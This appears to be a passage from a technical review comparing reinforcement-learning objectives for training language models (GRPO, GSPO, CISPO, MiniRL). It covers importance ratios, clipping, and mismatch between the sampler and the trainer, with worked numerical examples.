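GSPO's limits on $s$ are 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. If one token in a correct 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.3 and the rest have a ratio of 1, $s$ is 1.00026. GRPO with an upper limit of 0.27 drops that token, while GSPO keeps the whole answer. If every token instead has a ratio of 1.001, $s$ is also 1.001. GRPO then keeps every token, but GSPO drops the answer, which has become 2.7 times as likely overall.

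Because $s$ is an average, longer answers can change more before they reach the limit. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens can become about 1.5 times as likely, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times as likely.

The argument for GSPO is that the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does. Zheng, Liu and colleagues also object that GRPO bases each ratio on one sampled token, whereas importance sampling relies on an average over many samples. Using a single sample makes an estimate noisy but not biased, and a batch averages over many tokens. GSPO's correction is also inexact, because it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this normalization biases the estimate and that such methods still need hard clipping.

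In practice, the ratio $s$ mainly determines whether a sample contributes to the gradient and hardly affects how much it contributes. A correct answer that passes the mask has a ratio of at most 1.0004.

The experiments used a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer changed, so token ratios fluctuated widely. GRPO needed Routing Replay, which makes the trainer reuse the earlier choice of experts. GSPO trained stably without it. With four updates per batch, GSPO also learned faster than GRPO with Routing Replay, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues present these results as curves and say that GSPO was used to train the latest Qwen3 models.

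*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a shared ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit. This criticism is weak when the reward covers only the whole answer, because a token's ratio measures how far its probability has moved, not whether the token helped. The paper also argues that tight limits may slow learning, which is more plausible, but GSPO's curves against GRPO do not support it.

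MiniMax, which introduced CISPO, blames GRPO's clipping for discarding too many tokens, but Qwen's researchers got better results with GSPO, which discards many more. Neither report compares CISPO with GSPO, and the two teams used different models, data and training software, so each finding could be right for its own system.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Developers often have the training engine recompute the probabilities of sampled tokens under the old weights. At the first update the ratio is then exactly 1, which hides any disagreement between the engines. Write $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the probability under the inference engine and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the trainer's probability with the same weights. Zheng, Lin and colleagues split the full ratio into two factors:

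$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{engine discrepancy}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

Suppose the sampler gave a token probability 0.30, the trainer gives it 0.27 with the same weights, and the updated model gives it 0.33. The discrepancy is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, the staleness is 0.33/0.27 ≈ 1.22, and the full ratio is 0.33/0.30 = 1.1. GRPO with recomputed probabilities would weight the token by 1.22. MiniRL, the method used by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, clips based on the staleness but weights the token by the full ratio, 1.1. The KL correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* also multiplies by an importance ratio, so it depends on whether the denominator comes from the sampler or the trainer.

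Ignoring the discrepancy between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities biases the update. Suppose the trainer gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the sampler gives them 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11. If every sampled token has a coefficient of 1, the expected update to the logits should be zero. With this sampler it is $(-0.02,\ 0.01,\ 0.01)$, which moves the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's, which contain rounding errors. Multiplying each coefficient by $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$ makes the expected update zero.

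MiniMax ran into this problem in its large model. The reward did not rise, and the two engines' token probabilities had a correlation of just over 0.9. *MiniMax-M1* traces most of the error to very large values in the output layer. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation above 0.99, and the reward began to rise. The problem had not appeared in MiniMax's smaller, conventional models, so small controlled experiments might have missed it. This is a good reason to take reports from single large runs seriously.

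Zheng, Lin and colleagues ran the most systematic tests at scale, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They deliberately created a discrepancy between the engines by sampling in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit. With one update per batch, MiniRL was the most stable method and scored best. Without the correction for the discrepancy, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. Dividing by answer length lowered the scores but left training stable.

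They then made two, four or eight updates per batch. With two or four, training collapsed early unless it had both clipping and Routing Replay. The best form of replay depended on the number of updates:

| Updates per batch | Better choice of experts to reuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | none needed |
| 2 | those the trainer chose with the old weights |
| 4 or 8 | those the sampler chose |

Both forms have a drawback, because they train the model with experts it might no longer choose. Reusing the sampler's experts changes the model from the first update on, and Zheng, Lin and colleagues suspect that this change outweighs the benefit when the data are still fresh.

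They also expect CISPO to be unstable because it has no mask, and they cite MiniRL's collapse without clipping as evidence. That version of MiniRL capped the ratio at 5, so it had much the same form as CISPO, though its cap may have been far looser than MiniMax's. It collapsed with only two updates per batch, whereas MiniMax made 16 with CISPO. The experiment suggests that loose caps are risky on this model, but it doesn't settle whether CISPO works.

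The theory behind MiniRL uses token ratios to approximate the exact ratio of the whole answer. The product of token ratios $1+\delta_t$ is close to $1+\sum_t\delta_t$ when the deviations $\delta_t$ are small enough. For 1,000 ratios of 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With the same ratio at 32,768 tokens, the longest answer these runs allowed, the product is 26 and the approximation gives 4.3. Real deviations partly cancel, but not necessarily enough, so the support for MiniRL comes mainly from the experiments.

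These experiments are also in tension with the GSPO paper, which the same team released five months earlier. That paper calls GRPO's token ratios a fundamental mistake and presents Routing Replay as a workaround that GSPO makes unnecessary. Yet MiniRL uses token ratios, relies on Routing Replay and trains stably. Zheng, Lin and colleagues leave clipping by whole answers to future work, so it remains unclear which of the team's two methods is better.

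### Whether the ratio is necessary

In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim that clipping is important and the importance ratio is dispensable. They remove the ratio from the coefficient and keep the mask, which leaves $M_t(r-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward.

The derivation doesn't assume that the answers come from the current model. It starts by looking for a policy $\pi$ that raises the reward $r$ while staying close to the current policy $\pi_{\text{current}}$. For the best such policy, $r-\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{current}})$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, where $\tau$ controls how strongly $\pi$ is kept close to $\pi_{\text{current}}$. Taking one gradient step on a loss that penalizes squared differences in this quantity between pairs of answers gives REINFORCE with the group's average reward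 as its baseline.

The derivation justifies a single update but does not guarantee that training ends with a good policy, as Yao and colleagues show with an example. Three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and an old model produced them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58, so the expected gradients on the logits are −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. If the data never change, these gradients stay constant, and the model ends up always giving the second answer, although the third is better. An exact importance ratio would prevent this. Once the model gave the second answer 90% of the time and the third 10%, its average reward would be 0.82, and the second answer would start to lose probability because its reward is below that average.

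Clipping avoids most of the problems with out-of-date samples by keeping the model close to its data. With limits of 0.2, a favoured token that still has a gradient has a ratio of at most 1.2, so leaving the ratio out rarely changes its weight much. In tests on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the versions with and without the ratio performed almost identically on out-of-date samples, while REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Widening the limits to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up learning without harming stability, except when all the data came from the starting model. Xiong and colleagues also found that using ratios without clipping made rejection sampling worse.

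Zheng, Lin and colleagues saw training collapse without the ratio, but this doesn't contradict these results. They made one update per batch, so no samples were stale and the ratio corrected only the discrepancy between the training and inference engines. Yao and colleagues tested the correction for old weights, mostly on small models, where the engines probably agree better. Clipping based on staleness cannot detect a discrepancy that exists before the first update.

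### Cause or symptom of a collapse

A sharp rise in the training-inference mismatch often accompanies a collapse, but it is unclear which comes first. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows out of the optimization itself and is not a constant background error. It proposes halving the learning rate at regular intervals and argues that importance ratios alone can fail in long runs. MiniMax's fix is evidence that the mismatch caused the training problem in at least one case, since changing only the numerical precision allowed the reward to grow. Both can be true if a small initial error amplifies itself. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) studies the question by comparing against a reference without any mismatch, a control that developers' reports usually lack.

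The size of a numerical error also depends on the token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the mismatch as a shift in a token's log-odds, $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, that varies little with the token's probability. A shift of 0.2 raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.0122, a ratio of 1.22, and a probability of 0.9 to 0.917, a ratio of 1.02. If the mask used the full ratio, rounding alone could push an unlikely token past a limit of 1.2 before any training on it. The paper's method limits the shift, which gives likely tokens a tighter cap on the ratio. The method had the highest average over five benchmarks on three mixture-of-experts models.

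Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) find in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a correction that works for engine errors can fail for stale weights, and vice versa. They track the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the ratios weight the samples. It is 1 when all ratios are equal, and about 0.49 when seven ratios are 1 and an eighth is 6. On Qwen3-1.7B, importance weighting failed at the step where it fell below 0.5. Their method therefore treats the two errors separately. It centres the engine discrepancy, clips the ratio from stale weights, and gives the sampler the current weights whenever the effective sample size drops below 0.5.
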